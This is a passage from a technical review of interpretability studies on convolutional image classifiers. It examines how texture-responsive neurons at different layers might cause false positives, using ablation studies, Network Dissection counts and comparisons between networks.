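They also checked whether the groups represented what their top patches suggested. They masked each group and looked at the images whose "bee" score fell most. These images did show petals, greenery or bees, respectively.

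The published text doesn't give the number of false positives behind the main result or the share that changed. If the images come from ImageNet's validation set, which Cao and colleagues used for their experiments, there cannot be many, because at ResNet-50's accuracy of 74.0% an average class has about 13 false positives in that set. A separate comparison covers three classes, "bald eagle", "great white shark" and "bee", apparently with one misclassified image each. Masking NeurFlow's groups changed the probabilities in all three, while masking the groups from an older method, NeuCEPT, had an effect only for "bee".

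The paper's larger test covers 50 random classes, but it measures accuracy on those classes, not false positives. Masking the neurons NeurFlow chose lowered accuracy much more than masking the same number of random neurons. At one late layer of GoogLeNet, masking the chosen neurons lowered accuracy almost to zero, while masking random neurons had little effect.

This success is a problem for the fourth premise, which requires the network to keep its correct predictions. The petal and background groups are subsets of the neurons chosen for their importance to "bee", so masking them probably also harms the recognition of real bees on flowers. Cao and colleagues looked for the largest drops in score in images that included photographs of real bees. They do not report how many real bees the network missed after masking, or whether it classified the former false positives correctly.

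Masking random neurons is also too weak a control. Suppose the 2,048 neurons in the last layer together add 12 to the "bee" score, or about 0.006 each on average. Ten random neurons would add about 0.06, while ten neurons chosen for their importance might add 3. If the next class is one point behind, masking the ten important neurons changes the answer whether they respond to petals, wings or something else. A stricter control would mask neurons that add just as much to "bee" in the same picture but do not respond to petals or greenery.

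### What one neuron does for one class

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of single neurons on many more images. They switched off one neuron at a time in AlexNet networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Switching off a neuron that responds to beds lowered the Places network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom".

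With 200 validation images per class, these two classes lost about 76 correct answers, while the net loss over all 73,000 images was only about 150. An overall average therefore hides most of such a neuron's effect. Another neuron, which responds to waterfalls, halved the accuracy of the class "waterfall". In the fifth convolutional layer, more than half of the neurons reduced the accuracy of at least one class by over ten points.

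Removing several neurons reduces accuracy more than removing one. Zhou and colleagues removed neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy for a given class. Averaged over all classes, accuracy for the class fell by about 28% after five neurons and by more than 40% after ten, while removing random neurons made a negligible difference. They chose the neurons using the same accuracy results they then reported, which probably exaggerates the drop somewhat.

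These are losses of correct answers, but the experiment also indirectly tests for false positives. If the bed neuron had caused the network to label hotel lobbies "bedroom", switching it off should have corrected some of those answers and raised the accuracy of the lobby class. Zhou and colleagues did see some classes improve, but only slightly, and those classes had no apparent connection with what the neuron responded to. Switching off a single neuron seems to cause many more errors than it corrects, although small corrections spread over many classes could have gone unnoticed.

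How selectively a neuron responds to a class is an unreliable guide to the damage its removal causes. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, point to earlier experiments in which removing the most selective neurons had inconsistent effects. To find out why, they sorted the neurons of each layer by two quantities:

- selectivity, the average activation for the class minus the average for other classes
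- magnitude, the average activation over all images

The researchers divided each layer into 16 groups of equal size, switched off one group at a time, and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking. It fell furthest when they switched off neurons that were both highly selective and highly active. Many neurons that were selective but weakly active made little difference. This pattern held on average in four networks, though the test covered 50 classes in AlexNet and only eight in each of the others. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, other groups mattered too.

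The size of the effect also varied between classes. Removing the most damaging group from one AlexNet layer lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, but no group in any layer lowered "junco", a bird, by more than 60.

For the texture argument, this means that a neuron with a clear preference for mesh may have almost no influence on the answer.

### Redundancy

Switching off one neuron can also understate its role, because others may respond to the same texture. Suppose three mesh neurons each add 0.8 to the score for "volleyball", and that score is 1.0 higher than the score for the dog's class. Switching off one of the three leaves "volleyball" ahead by 0.2, while switching off two puts it behind by 0.6. A researcher who tested the neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

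Common training methods increase this overlap. Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, on half the channels of the fifth convolutional layer. Removing one neuron from that layer then did much less damage to any single class. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training and is standard in ResNets, also spread the information about a class over more neurons. The bed neuron's large effect may therefore be less typical of ResNet-50 than of the plain AlexNet where Zhou and colleagues found it.

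In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) compared removing a pattern from the picture with removing it from the network. Sharma trained a classifier to recognise 70 families of aircraft and used a sparse autoencoder to split its last layer of activations into features. The comparison covered eight features, for parts such as landing gear and rows of windows, with 50 examples of each.

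| | Answers changed | Average fall in the true class's score |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring the region where the feature is active | 22.0% | 4.50 |
| Blurring a random region of the same size | 4.5% | 1.07 |
| Suppressing the feature everywhere in the image | 0% | 0.10 |

The regions clearly mattered, but no single feature provided enough evidence to change an answer. The blurred region can also contain other parts of the aircraft, which explains some of the difference. Rows of windows, the most texture-like pattern, had a fairly modest effect. Blurring them on airliners changed 12% of the answers, compared with 6% for random regions.

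Masking whole groups of neurons, as NeurFlow does, reduces the redundancy problem but doesn't remove it, because NeurFlow keeps only 16 neurons per target and could leave other petal neurons active.

### States that photographs never produce

Setting a neuron to zero can also overstate its role. Suppose a neuron has a pooled activation of 1.0 in ordinary pictures and 1.5 in pictures with a fence, and its weight for "volleyball" is 2. Setting it to zero lowers the score by 3.0, but the fence accounts for only 1.0 of that. If "volleyball" was ahead by 2.0, the answer changes, and the change is wrongly attributed to the fence when most of the drop comes from the neuron's normal activity.

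Silencing a neuron in an earlier layer can also disturb the network in ways unrelated to texture. Later layers have learned to process the combinations of activations that photographs produce, and a neuron that is nearly always active may never have been silent during training. Highly active neurons are the most prone to this problem, so it may explain part of the pattern that Hayne and colleagues found.

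A more careful test replaces the activation with a realistic value, such as the neuron's average or its activation in the same picture with the fence edited out. Passing activations through the autoencoder also distorts them slightly, even when nothing is suppressed, so Sharma measured each effect against activations that had passed through it without suppression. NeurFlow's comparison with random neurons is a weaker safeguard, because random neurons may be less active than the chosen ones.

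### Repair as a further test

If researchers have correctly identified the cause of a class's false positives, correcting it should reduce them without harming other predictions. SpuFix, the correction that Neuhaus and colleagues built, works on the components of neural PCA, which are combinations of neurons. For each class, it subtracts the positive contributions of the components that people had marked as spurious:

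new score(c) = score(c) − Σₗ max(α(l,x), 0)

Here α(l,x) is component l's contribution to the class score, and the sum runs over the spurious components of class c. Suppose an image of an empty feeder scores 9.0 for "hummingbird" and 8.0 for the next class, and the feeder component contributes 1.4 of the 9.0. The corrected score is 7.6, so the classifier no longer predicts "hummingbird". If the component's contribution is negative, as it may be for a hummingbird in flight with no feeder in the image, the score stays the same.

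Since α measures the difference from an average photograph of the class, SpuFix removes only the excess above that average. This avoids the exaggeration caused by setting a neuron to zero.

Neuhaus and colleagues tested the correction on Spurious ImageNet, again using the average AUC over its 100 classes, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Network | AUC before | AUC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
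|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |

For the robust ResNet-50, the correction closed about 36% of the gap to a perfect score and lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Neuhaus and colleagues note that some of the lost answers had been right for the wrong reason, for example when the puck was outside the cropped picture. This result is the best available evidence that a correction can weaken a spurious trigger while keeping most correct answers.

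However, Neuhaus and colleagues had chosen the test photographs partly for their high α in the robust network, so subtracting α was bound to lower their scores. The other two networks provide a more independent test. For each, they looked for the direction in the last layer that varied most closely with α over the class's training photographs. The correction closed only 8% of the gap for ConvNeXt-L and 21% for VOLO-D5, perhaps because the matched direction captures only part of what those networks use.

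The AUC also does not show what replaced the false predictions. In a study of grape diseases, Wang removed the class "mosaic virus disease" from the training data, retrained the detector, and again counted its false boxes on the other crops. Many of the false predictions reappeared with other class labels. The counts below come from photographs loaded at a lower resolution, so the totals differ from the earlier one.

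| Class | False boxes before | After removing the class |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic virus disease | 5,379 | 0 |
| Botrytis | 3,537 | 5,350 |
| Downy mildew | 215 | 1,225 |
| All six classes | 9,176 | 7,056 |

Removing the class eliminated 5,379 false boxes, but the remaining classes gained 3,259, about 61% as many. The removal also cut the number of training images by about a tenth, which may have affected the counts.

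Keeping the class but shrinking its training boxes to a quarter of their area worked better. Its false boxes fell by 66%, and the total fell to 5,971. Wang then enlarged the very small boxes for black rot, another disease, to about the size of those for mosaic virus, but the detector still did not report black rot in any of the 5,156 photographs. Box size therefore affects how many false positives an over-predicted class receives but is not enough to make a class over-predicted. Wang trained each version only once and did not examine neurons, so the study cannot show which neurons led the detector to favour mosaic virus.

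A classifier has even fewer ways to avoid false positives than a detector, because it must always return a name, whereas a detector can leave an image without a box. If the class list has no name for an empty bird feeder, suppressing "hummingbird" only replaces one wrong answer with another. A repair should therefore count as a success only if the classifier correctly names the pictures that have a valid name and does not over-predict a new class for the rest.

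### The share of a class's excess predictions

A search found no studies that measure how much of a class's over-prediction is explained by identified neurons. In the closest result, Wong and colleagues corrected more than 30% of all misclassifications in their network with the sparse last layer by setting a single neuron to zero. The network misclassifies 27.8% of ImageNet's validation images, so an average class has about 14 false positives, and removing one neuron corrects about four of them.

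Wong and colleagues chose the neuron separately for each error, so those four corrections may require four different neurons. They do not report how many correct answers the classifier would lose if a chosen neuron stayed off for every picture. The figure covers errors of all kinds, including those unrelated to texture.

The sparse network also has much less redundancy than a standard one. Removing the ten neurons with the largest weights for each class lowered its accuracy to 10.8%, compared with 55.2% for the standard network. So changing a single neuron would probably correct a smaller share of the standard network's errors.

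Measuring the share for one class would require counting its predictions before and after switching off the neurons. The numbers in this table are invented and continue the earlier example of a "volleyball" class with 50 true images. The control neurons do not respond to mesh but add as much to the class score as the mesh neurons.

| | All neurons on | Mesh neurons off | Control neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
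| Predictions | 80 | 58 | 70 |
| Correct predictions | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| False positives | 40 | 22 | 34 |
| Excess over the 50 true images | 30 | 8 | 20 |

Switching off the mesh neurons lowers the excess by 22 predictions, or 73%. Four of those 22 were correct, and switching off the control neurons, which have no connection to mesh, lowers the excess by 10. The difference between the two reductions, 12 predictions or 40% of the excess, is a fairer estimate of what the mesh neurons contribute.

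ImageNet's validation set is too small for this, because percentages would be unstable for a class with about 13 false positives and an excess of two or three. The study would need thousands of photographs chosen without regard to the classifier's errors, and people would have to check which ones show mesh and which contain a volleyball.

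## How texture responses change from early to late layers

A neuron's position is the layer it belongs to, while a network's depth is its total number of layers. Whether a position is early or late depends on the network's depth. Layer 5 is the last convolutional layer in AlexNet but one of the first in ResNet-50. An early neuron can affect the class scores only through the layers above it, so whether its response to mesh causes false positives depends on how later neurons process it.

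### How receptive fields grow

A 3 × 3 filter covers only nine positions of the layer below, but each of those positions already depends on a patch of the image. The width of a neuron's receptive field is:

field = field in the layer below + (filter width − 1) × spacing

The spacing is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in the layer below. It starts at 1, and each layer multiplies it by its stride, the number of positions the filter moves at each step. The network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014) has five convolutional layers. Pooling steps, which keep the largest value in each 3 × 3 block, follow the first two. Its filter widths and strides give these receptive fields for a picture 224 pixels wide:

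| Step | Filter width | Stride | Receptive field (pixels) | Spacing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Pooling | 3 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Layer 2 | 5 | 2 | 27 | 8 |
| Pooling | 3 | 2 | 43 | 16 |
| Layer 3 | 3 | 1 | 75 | 16 |
| Layer 4 | 3 | 1 | 107 | 16 |
| Layer 5 | 3 | 1 | 139 | 16 |

Suppose a fence has openings 20 pixels wide. A layer 1 neuron can respond only to a piece of one wire, and a layer 2 neuron to a single opening or crossing. Layer 3 is the first layer whose receptive fields are large enough to include the repetition that makes the fence a texture, since they cover three or four openings side by side. A layer 5 neuron covers about seven openings, so its receptive field can also include the edge of a net or a nearby player. If the mesh were finer, the repetition would already fit in a layer 2 receptive field.

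An early neuron that responds equally to nets and fences is harmless by itself and even useful, since both contain a grid. A made-up example has two early neurons and two late ones. Each late neuron adds up the early activations, subtracts a constant and sets negative results to zero.

| | Volleyball net | Wire fence |
|---|---|---|
| Early neuron for grids | 2 | 2 |
| Early neuron for white bands | 2 | 0 |
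| Late neuron A (sum − 3) | 1 | 0 |
| Late neuron B (sum − 1) | 3 | 1 |

Neuron A activates only when the grid appears with the white band along the top of the net, so it stays at zero for the fence. The grid alone is enough to activate neuron B. If B is in the last convolutional layer, has a weight of 2 for "volleyball" and responds this way across the whole map, the fence adds 2 to the "volleyball" score. The early neurons are the same in both cases, so a researcher who found only the early grid neuron could not tell whether the network makes this mistake.

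### Texture neurons in each layer

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports neuron counts for each layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205, a set of photographs of 205 kinds of scene. People described the image patches that most activated each neuron, and other people checked the descriptions. The table counts the neurons whose descriptions passed this check, except the few that matched materials or whole scenes.

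| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| With a confirmed description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |

Colour and texture neurons dominate the first two layers, and object neurons dominate the last three. Texture neurons make up between 17% and 21% of all neurons in each of the first four layers, then fall to 9% in the fifth. The share of object neurons rises from 2% to 45% across the layers, mostly offset by declines in colour neurons and in neurons that nobody could describe.

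In the middle of the network, the automatic labels include more textures than objects, the reverse of the table above. In MIT CSAIL's list for layer 3 of an AlexNet trained on Places205, 101 of the 384 neurons have labels, 57 for textures and 31 for objects. One likely reason for the difference is that a neuron needs an IoU (its overlap with the regions people marked) of at least 0.04 to get an automatic label, while the table has no such requirement.

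Another 23 neurons on the list fall just below the threshold, with scores that round to 0.04. Including them would raise the total by almost a quarter and the number of "grid" neurons from 10 to 13, but the share of textures would fall only from 56% to 55%. The threshold therefore affects the apparent number of texture neurons in a layer more than their share of the labelled neurons.

The list of concepts affects the results even more. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, after training on 365 kinds of scene. Neurons in the last of these layers matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. They matched no textures only because the list of 1,825 concepts did not include any.

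Labels in the first layer need particular care. For an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, MIT CSAIL lists labels for 13 of the layer's 96 neurons, of which six are textures, six are colours and one is "sky". Five of the six texture neurons are labelled "veined". The layer's filters cover 11 × 11 pixels, too few to recognise a sky or a network of veins, so these neurons probably respond to smooth pale areas and thin lines. None of the 13 is labelled "grid".

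### Shape and texture measured with pairs of images

Network Dissection gives each neuron one label, although a neuron may respond to both shape and texture. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, avoided labels by comparing pairs of images that share only one of the two. They took photographs containing a single object from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection, and used style transfer to give each photograph five different textures. They then formed two kinds of pair:

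- A texture pair shows two different kinds of object with the same texture.
- A shape pair shows the same photograph with two different textures.

For each neuron, the correlation between its activations on two images was calculated across many pairs that shared a texture and many that shared a shape. A neuron that responds only to texture has a high correlation for texture pairs and a low one for shape pairs. If the activations follow a normal distribution, a correlation of ρ means that the mutual information between the two activations is at least −½ log(1 − ρ²).

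Islam and colleagues then summed the correlations over a layer's neurons to get one score for texture and one for shape. They applied a softmax to these two scores and a fixed baseline score to get the layer's shares for texture, shape and a remainder. The shares estimate how much of the layer represents each property, but do not classify individual neurons.

They also tested how much information about objects each stage contains. A stage is a group of layers whose maps have the same size. They kept the network fixed and trained a small add-on, called a read-out, to mark the object's pixels using one stage's activations. They trained a second read-out to also identify the object at each pixel. The last two columns give the average overlap with the correct regions, where 100 is perfect. All results are for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

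| Stage | Texture share | Shape share | Outline | Outline and name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.2% | 12.5% | 44.7 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 40.2% | 14.1% | 52.7 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 39.5% | 14.6% | 59.6 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 37.9% | 15.3% | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| 5 | 33.8% | 17.0% | 70.6 | 50.9 |

The texture share falls towards the end of the network but is still twice the shape share in the last stage. An object's outline is about as easy to recover from stage 4 as from stage 5, but its class is considerably easier to recover from stage 5. A network that mistakes a fence for a net may therefore make the error mostly in these last two stages, where information about object classes builds up, but the experiment did not test this.

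The early stages may contain almost no shape information, although Islam and colleagues report a surprising amount. Their shares come from a softmax, which never gives a share of zero, and they fit a calculation that uses average correlations as the scores and 1 as the baseline score. Suppose a layer responds almost only to texture, with an average correlation of 0.95 for texture pairs. Its average for shape pairs would be about −0.25, because if one image has the texture that excites a neuron most, the other must have one of the four remaining textures. Softmax would then give texture about 42% and shape about 13%, which is almost exactly what Islam and colleagues report for stage 1.

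The baseline for the outline scores is a read-out trained on the last stage of a ResNet-50 with random weights, which scored 48.0 for outlines and 6.1 for outlines with names. A read-out from the first stage of the trained network scored lower on both.

Larger receptive fields probably explain much of the change between stages. Islam and colleagues applied the same method to the last stage of a BagNet, whose receptive fields never exceed 9 × 9 pixels. The shares there were 41.1% for texture and 13.5% for shape, close to those in the first two stages of ResNet-50. This suggests that a stage's late position in the network is not enough to produce the shift towards shape.

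In AlexNet, the texture share fell from 35.0% in the first convolutional layer to 24.5% in the fifth, then rose to 30.6% in the second of the fully connected layers that follow. Neurons in these fully connected layers receive input from the whole image, so a smaller receptive field cannot explain the rise.

All these shares are based on only five textures, so testing grids and nets might give different numbers. The shares also depend on the method. In the last stage of ResNet-50, the image-pair method attributes 692 of 2,048 dimensions to texture, while Network Dissection finds 499 neurons that respond to texture, material or colour.

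### Removing shape and texture neurons

To test whether the neurons they had identified mattered, Islam and colleagues ranked those in the last stage by how much information they carried about shape, texture or the remainder. They set the top 300 of each group to zero and ran the existing read-outs again without retraining them. These are the results for the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50:

| Neurons removed | Outline | Outline and name |
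|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6 | 50.9 |
| 300 for shape | 61.6 | 38.0 |
| 300 for texture | 66.3 | 37.6 |
| 300 for the remainder | 62.9 | 40.0 |

Removing the shape neurons lowered the outline score by 9.0 points, about twice as much as removing the texture neurons did. For outlines with names, the two losses were almost equal, at 12.9 and 13.3 points. So even at the end of the network, information about what an object is seems to depend on texture neurons as much as on shape neurons.

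The evidence that the groups have separate roles is weaker. When 200 neurons were removed instead of 300, removing shape neurons lowered the outline score by the same amount as removing texture neurons. In both cases, removing the remainder neurons, which should matter least, lowered the score more than removing texture neurons. The experiment also measured how well a read-out marked objects, not which class the network predicted, so it provides no evidence about false positives.

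Islam and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures, whose textures give no clue to the object. Compared with ordinary training, this barely changed the first three stages but lowered the texture share in the last stage from 33.8% to 23.3%. They report that removing shape neurons harmed this network more than the ordinary one. However, its scores before removal match those of a three-layer read-out, while the ordinary network's match those of a one-layer read-out. The extra damage could therefore come from the read-out rather than the network.

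### Texture responses in late layers

The most frequent labels are generally textures in early layers and objects in late layers, but texture neurons also occur in the last convolutional layer. Bau and colleagues describe that layer of the scene-trained AlexNet as representing many objects and textures. Raters agreed with the descriptions of its 23 texture neurons 96% of the time. They accepted the automatic labels for the same neurons only 39% of the time, compared with 75% for object neurons, so a late neuron labeled "grid" may respond to something else.

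The training task also matters. MIT CSAIL reports that in an AlexNet trained without human labels, at least ten neurons in the last convolutional layer have the label "lined".

For some neurons, the distinction between texture and object depends on how the neuron is labelled. Network Dissection labelled one neuron in the fourth layer of the scene-trained AlexNet "chequered", while people described it as responding to windows. A façade with rows of windows fits both descriptions. An object label also doesn't rule out a texture response, since Gale and colleagues found that late neurons known as object detectors respond to many pictures without the object.

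A late neuron can get its texture response from an earlier layer, as neuron B does in the example with the net and the fence. It can also produce the response itself by combining early neurons for horizontal and vertical lines, in which case there may be no early grid neuron. In a ResNet, shortcuts add the input of each block of layers to its output, so a late channel can also carry a response that an earlier block produced.

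Neurons may also retain responses to an object's surroundings from earlier in training. Zhou and colleagues followed neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer as the network learned to classify scenes. Two of them matched "road" before they matched "car" and "airplane". Some of the response to the road surface may have remained, but the researchers did not report testing this.

### Human texture categories and Gram matrices

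If only early layers represented texture, they should also be the best at telling textures apart. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* compared five layers, from early to late, in each of 12 networks trained on ImageNet. It represented each picture by the layer's Gram matrix, whose entry for channels i and j is:

G(i,j) = Σₘ F(i,m) · F(j,m)

F(i,m) is the activation of channel i at position m. In an invented example, one channel responds to horizontal lines, another responds to vertical lines, and the picture has four positions.

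| Picture | Horizontal lines | Vertical lines | G for the two channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 8 |
| Stripes in two directions, side by side | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0 |

Each channel has the same average activation in both pictures, but the Gram matrix differs between them because only the grid has both kinds of line in the same place. Rearranging the positions doesn't change the matrix, which makes it suitable for describing textures.

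The study sorted the 5,640 photographs of the Describable Textures Dataset into 47 clusters with similar Gram matrices at each of five layers, then measured how much information the clusters shared with the 47 human labels. Perfect agreement would give log₂ 47, or about 5.5 bits. The shared information generally rose from early to late layers and was highest in the last of the five for most networks, but it never exceeded about 2.7 bits, which is what a perfect sorting into six or seven equally large groups of textures would give.

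Late layers separate human texture categories better than early layers, though far from perfectly. Part of this advantage may come from recognising objects. About a quarter of the photographs contain an object from an ImageNet class, so a late layer could group cobwebbed pictures together because it recognises spider webs. Repeating the comparison without those photographs would show how much of the improvement comes from texture itself.

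Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, started from the opposite direction. Instead of examining a trained network, they built one whose initial weights carry out a known procedure for classifying textures, the scattering transform:

1. Slide small wave-shaped filters of different widths and directions over the picture.
2. Take the absolute value of each result, which measures how strongly lines of that width and direction occur at each position.
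3. Apply further filters to these maps, which measures how the strength of the lines varies across the picture.
4. Average the results over an area, so that exact positions matter less.

For a fence, the first filters respond to the wires, and later filters respond to how regularly the wires repeat. The procedure assumes that a single picture is enough to estimate its texture statistics. Zhang and colleagues then train the network on real pictures but limit how far its weights can change from their initial values, so each step roughly keeps its known meaning.

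This shows how successive layers can compute a texture class from simpler patterns, and so why texture responses can arise in later layers, but it does not show that a classifier trained on ImageNet works this way. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that networks in general estimate statistics that separate the classes better with each layer. Even if they do, a false positive could still occur if a later neuron treats two well-separated textures as the same object.

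### Tracing one false positive through the layers

A researcher would need the original photograph, a copy with the fence edited out, and photographs of real volleyball nets to explain layer by layer how the network responds to the dog in front of the fence. Comparing the first two would show which neurons in each layer respond to the fence. Comparing the fence with the nets would show at which layer the network stops distinguishing between them. For example, an early layer might still respond to the thickness of the wire, while a later one responds to the fence and the nets in the same way.

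Similar responses in successive layers do not show that one causes the other, so the trace also needs interventions. The researcher could give the early grid neurons the activations they had in the edited copy and let the rest of the network recompute its answer. A second run would do the same but hold the late mesh neuron at its original activation. In this invented example, the late neuron has a weight of 2 for "volleyball":

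| Change to the network | Late mesh neuron | "Volleyball" score | Dog's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Early grid neurons as in the edited copy | 0.3 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| The same, with the late neuron held at 1.2 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

The first change corrects the answer, but the error returns when the late neuron is held at its original value. The early neurons therefore affect the "volleyball" score through the late neuron. If the score had stayed at 3.6 in the last row, they would have been affecting it some other way. Repeating the interventions on photographs of real volleyball matches would show whether the network needs this pathway to classify them correctly.

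None of the studies described so far traces a false positive in this way. NeurFlow comes closest because it works backwards from a class through successive layers, but the neuron groups behind its "bee" result are all in the last block of ResNet-50. In their 2020 study of VGG-16, Bau and colleagues removed neurons from only the last convolutional layer. The four neurons there that mattered most for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the 20 most important lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Snow is mainly a texture, so at least one late texture response probably matters for this class, but the experiment does not show which earlier neurons produce it.

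## How texture responses differ between networks

The neuron that seems to respond to some grids as it does to nets comes from a comparison of two networks. Kondapaneni and colleagues looked for visual patterns that ResNet-50 had learned and the smaller ResNet-18 had not. One of their examples concerns the class "volleyball", and they call some pictures of nets and grids in it "over-predicted". The term does not mean here that a network named "volleyball" too often.

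### Predicting one network's concepts from another's neurons

The method compares the neurons that feed the class scores. For ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 it works as follows:

1. Collect images that either network assigned to the class. Cut each into 16 patches, enlarge every patch to the size of a full image, and record both networks' pooled activations.
2. Split ResNet-50's activations into ten concepts. A concept is a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons, and each patch gets a coefficient for how strongly it shows that pattern.
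3. Fit a regression that estimates each ResNet-50 coefficient as a weighted sum of ResNet-18's activations. A penalty on the weights sets most of them to zero, so only some of the neurons contribute.
4. On images held back from the fitting, correlate the estimates with the real coefficients.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are:

A₅₀ ≈ U · W

Û = A₁₈ · V

A₅₀ and A₁₈ are the two networks' activations, with one row per patch. U contains the actual coefficients, W the concepts, V the regression's weights and Û the estimates. A correlation near 1 means that ResNet-18's neurons carry the same information as the concept, while a correlation near 0 means that the regression found no weighted sum of those neurons' activations that reproduces the concept.

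Kondapaneni and colleagues checked the method on two ResNet-18 networks trained on bird photographs. For the first network, they added a pink square to 70% of the pictures of one species, the common eider. For the second, they added it to half the pictures of every species, so it didn't help identify any of them. The first network learned a concept for the square, and predicting that concept from the second network's neurons gave a correlation of about zero. Since the networks had the same architecture, the difference came from whether the square was linked to a species in the training pictures.

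### The volleyball-net neuron

The ResNet-50 concept for "volleyball" responds to players in action, especially to hands and arms near or above the net. ResNet-18 had no good match for it. The regression's estimates were too low for close-ups of volleyballs and for players at the net, and too high for balls high in the air and for close-ups of nets and grids.

To find out why, Kondapaneni and colleagues looked at the six neurons that contributed most to the estimates. All six belong to ResNet-18, although the concept they predict belongs to ResNet-50. Neuron 297 responds to close-ups of nets with hands or arms in the frame, and neuron 340 to athletes in indoor gyms. Neuron 465 responds to the edges between a net and the background, though three of its example patches seem to show some other grid. The neuron also responds to balls high in the air, so it may be polysemantic.

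Such a neuron can lead to an "over-predicted" patch. In an example with invented numbers, the regression adds 0.2 times the activation of a net neuron to 0.1 times the activation of a hands neuron.

| Patch | Net neuron | Hands neuron | Estimate | Real ResNet-50 coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands above a net | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Close-up of a grid | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The grid is over-predicted because the regression's estimate for this concept exceeds its real coefficient by 0.5. "Over-predicted" does not refer here to how often a network returns the label "volleyball". The regression doesn't use ResNet-18's own weights for that class, so a network with this net neuron could still give the grid a low "volleyball" score if other neurons lowered that score.

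The volleyball case therefore supports only the second premise of the causal argument, that certain neurons respond to a texture when the object is absent. Kondapaneni and colleagues did not count false "volleyball" labels or switch neuron 465 off. The evidence for the second premise is also weak, because it consists of a few patches judged by eye. Those patches came from pictures that at least one of the networks had already labeled "volleyball", and many of those pictures presumably show the game.

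The case also does not show that ResNet-50 has no such neurons. It concerns a ResNet-50 concept that ResNet-18 lacks, so a response to grids that both networks share would not stand out.

A second ResNet-18 trained from different random weights might not have the same neuron either. The paper compares only one ResNet-18 with one ResNet-50. When Kondapaneni and colleagues fine-tuned the same transformer twice with different random seeds, the average similarity between the two versions' concepts was 0.89, compared with 0.80 between two transformers pretrained in different ways. The random seed changed some concepts, but less than the kind of pretraining did.

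Networks seem to differ least in their early layers. In all four pairs that Kondapaneni and colleagues compared, concepts were most similar in the early layers, became less similar with depth, and then became slightly more similar near the end. Simple responses to lines and fine textures are therefore probably common to many networks, while the late responses that feed the class scores vary more.

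### More layers and fewer textures per class

Counting textures is one way to compare networks of different depth. As described earlier, Hoak and colleagues used the Texture Association Value to give every ImageNet validation image a texture label. They then counted how many different labels occurred within an average class, grouping the images first by their true class and then by the class the network predicted:

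| Network | Textures per true class | Textures per predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.13 | 3.08 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.42 | 2.53 |
| ResNet-152 | 2.84 | 2.10 |
| DenseNet-121 | 3.60 | 2.62 |
| DenseNet-169 | 3.39 | 2.42 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 3.42 | 2.68 |
| Inception v3 | 3.24 | 2.35 |
| ConvNeXt | 2.59 | 1.98 |

The count falls as layers are added in both the ResNet and DenseNet families, where the number in each network's name is its number of layers. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network and the largest of the eight, has the lowest count. The trend is the same in both columns. The paper's text states that smaller networks have fewer textures per predicted class, but its figures show the opposite.

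Hoak and colleagues offer two opposite interpretations. Larger networks may be less biased towards texture because they rely on fewer textures, or more biased because they associate each class strongly with a few specific textures. The number of textures is not enough to tell which is right. For example, a network that links "window screen" only to grids might label every grid "window screen", or it might do so only when it also detects a frame.

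A third explanation is that the count mostly reflects accuracy. Images that a network confidently assigns to the same class tend to get the same texture label. Suppose a class has 50 images, all correctly classified images share one texture label, and every three mistakes add another label. A network with 35 correct answers would have six textures for the class, and a network with 41 would have four, even if neither used texture.

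Accuracy cannot explain the second column in the same way, because each group there contains only images with the same prediction. However, a deeper network may make more confident predictions, which would also make its texture labels vary less within a predicted class.

The ResNets differ in more than depth. ResNet-50 has four times as many neurons as ResNet-18 in its last convolutional layer, and its blocks are designed differently. ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 are more alike in both respects, so the drop from 3.42 to 2.84 between them is better evidence of an effect of depth than the drop from 4.13 to 3.42 between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. But Hoak and colleagues downloaded the networks already trained instead of training them all the same way, so differences in training may also contribute.

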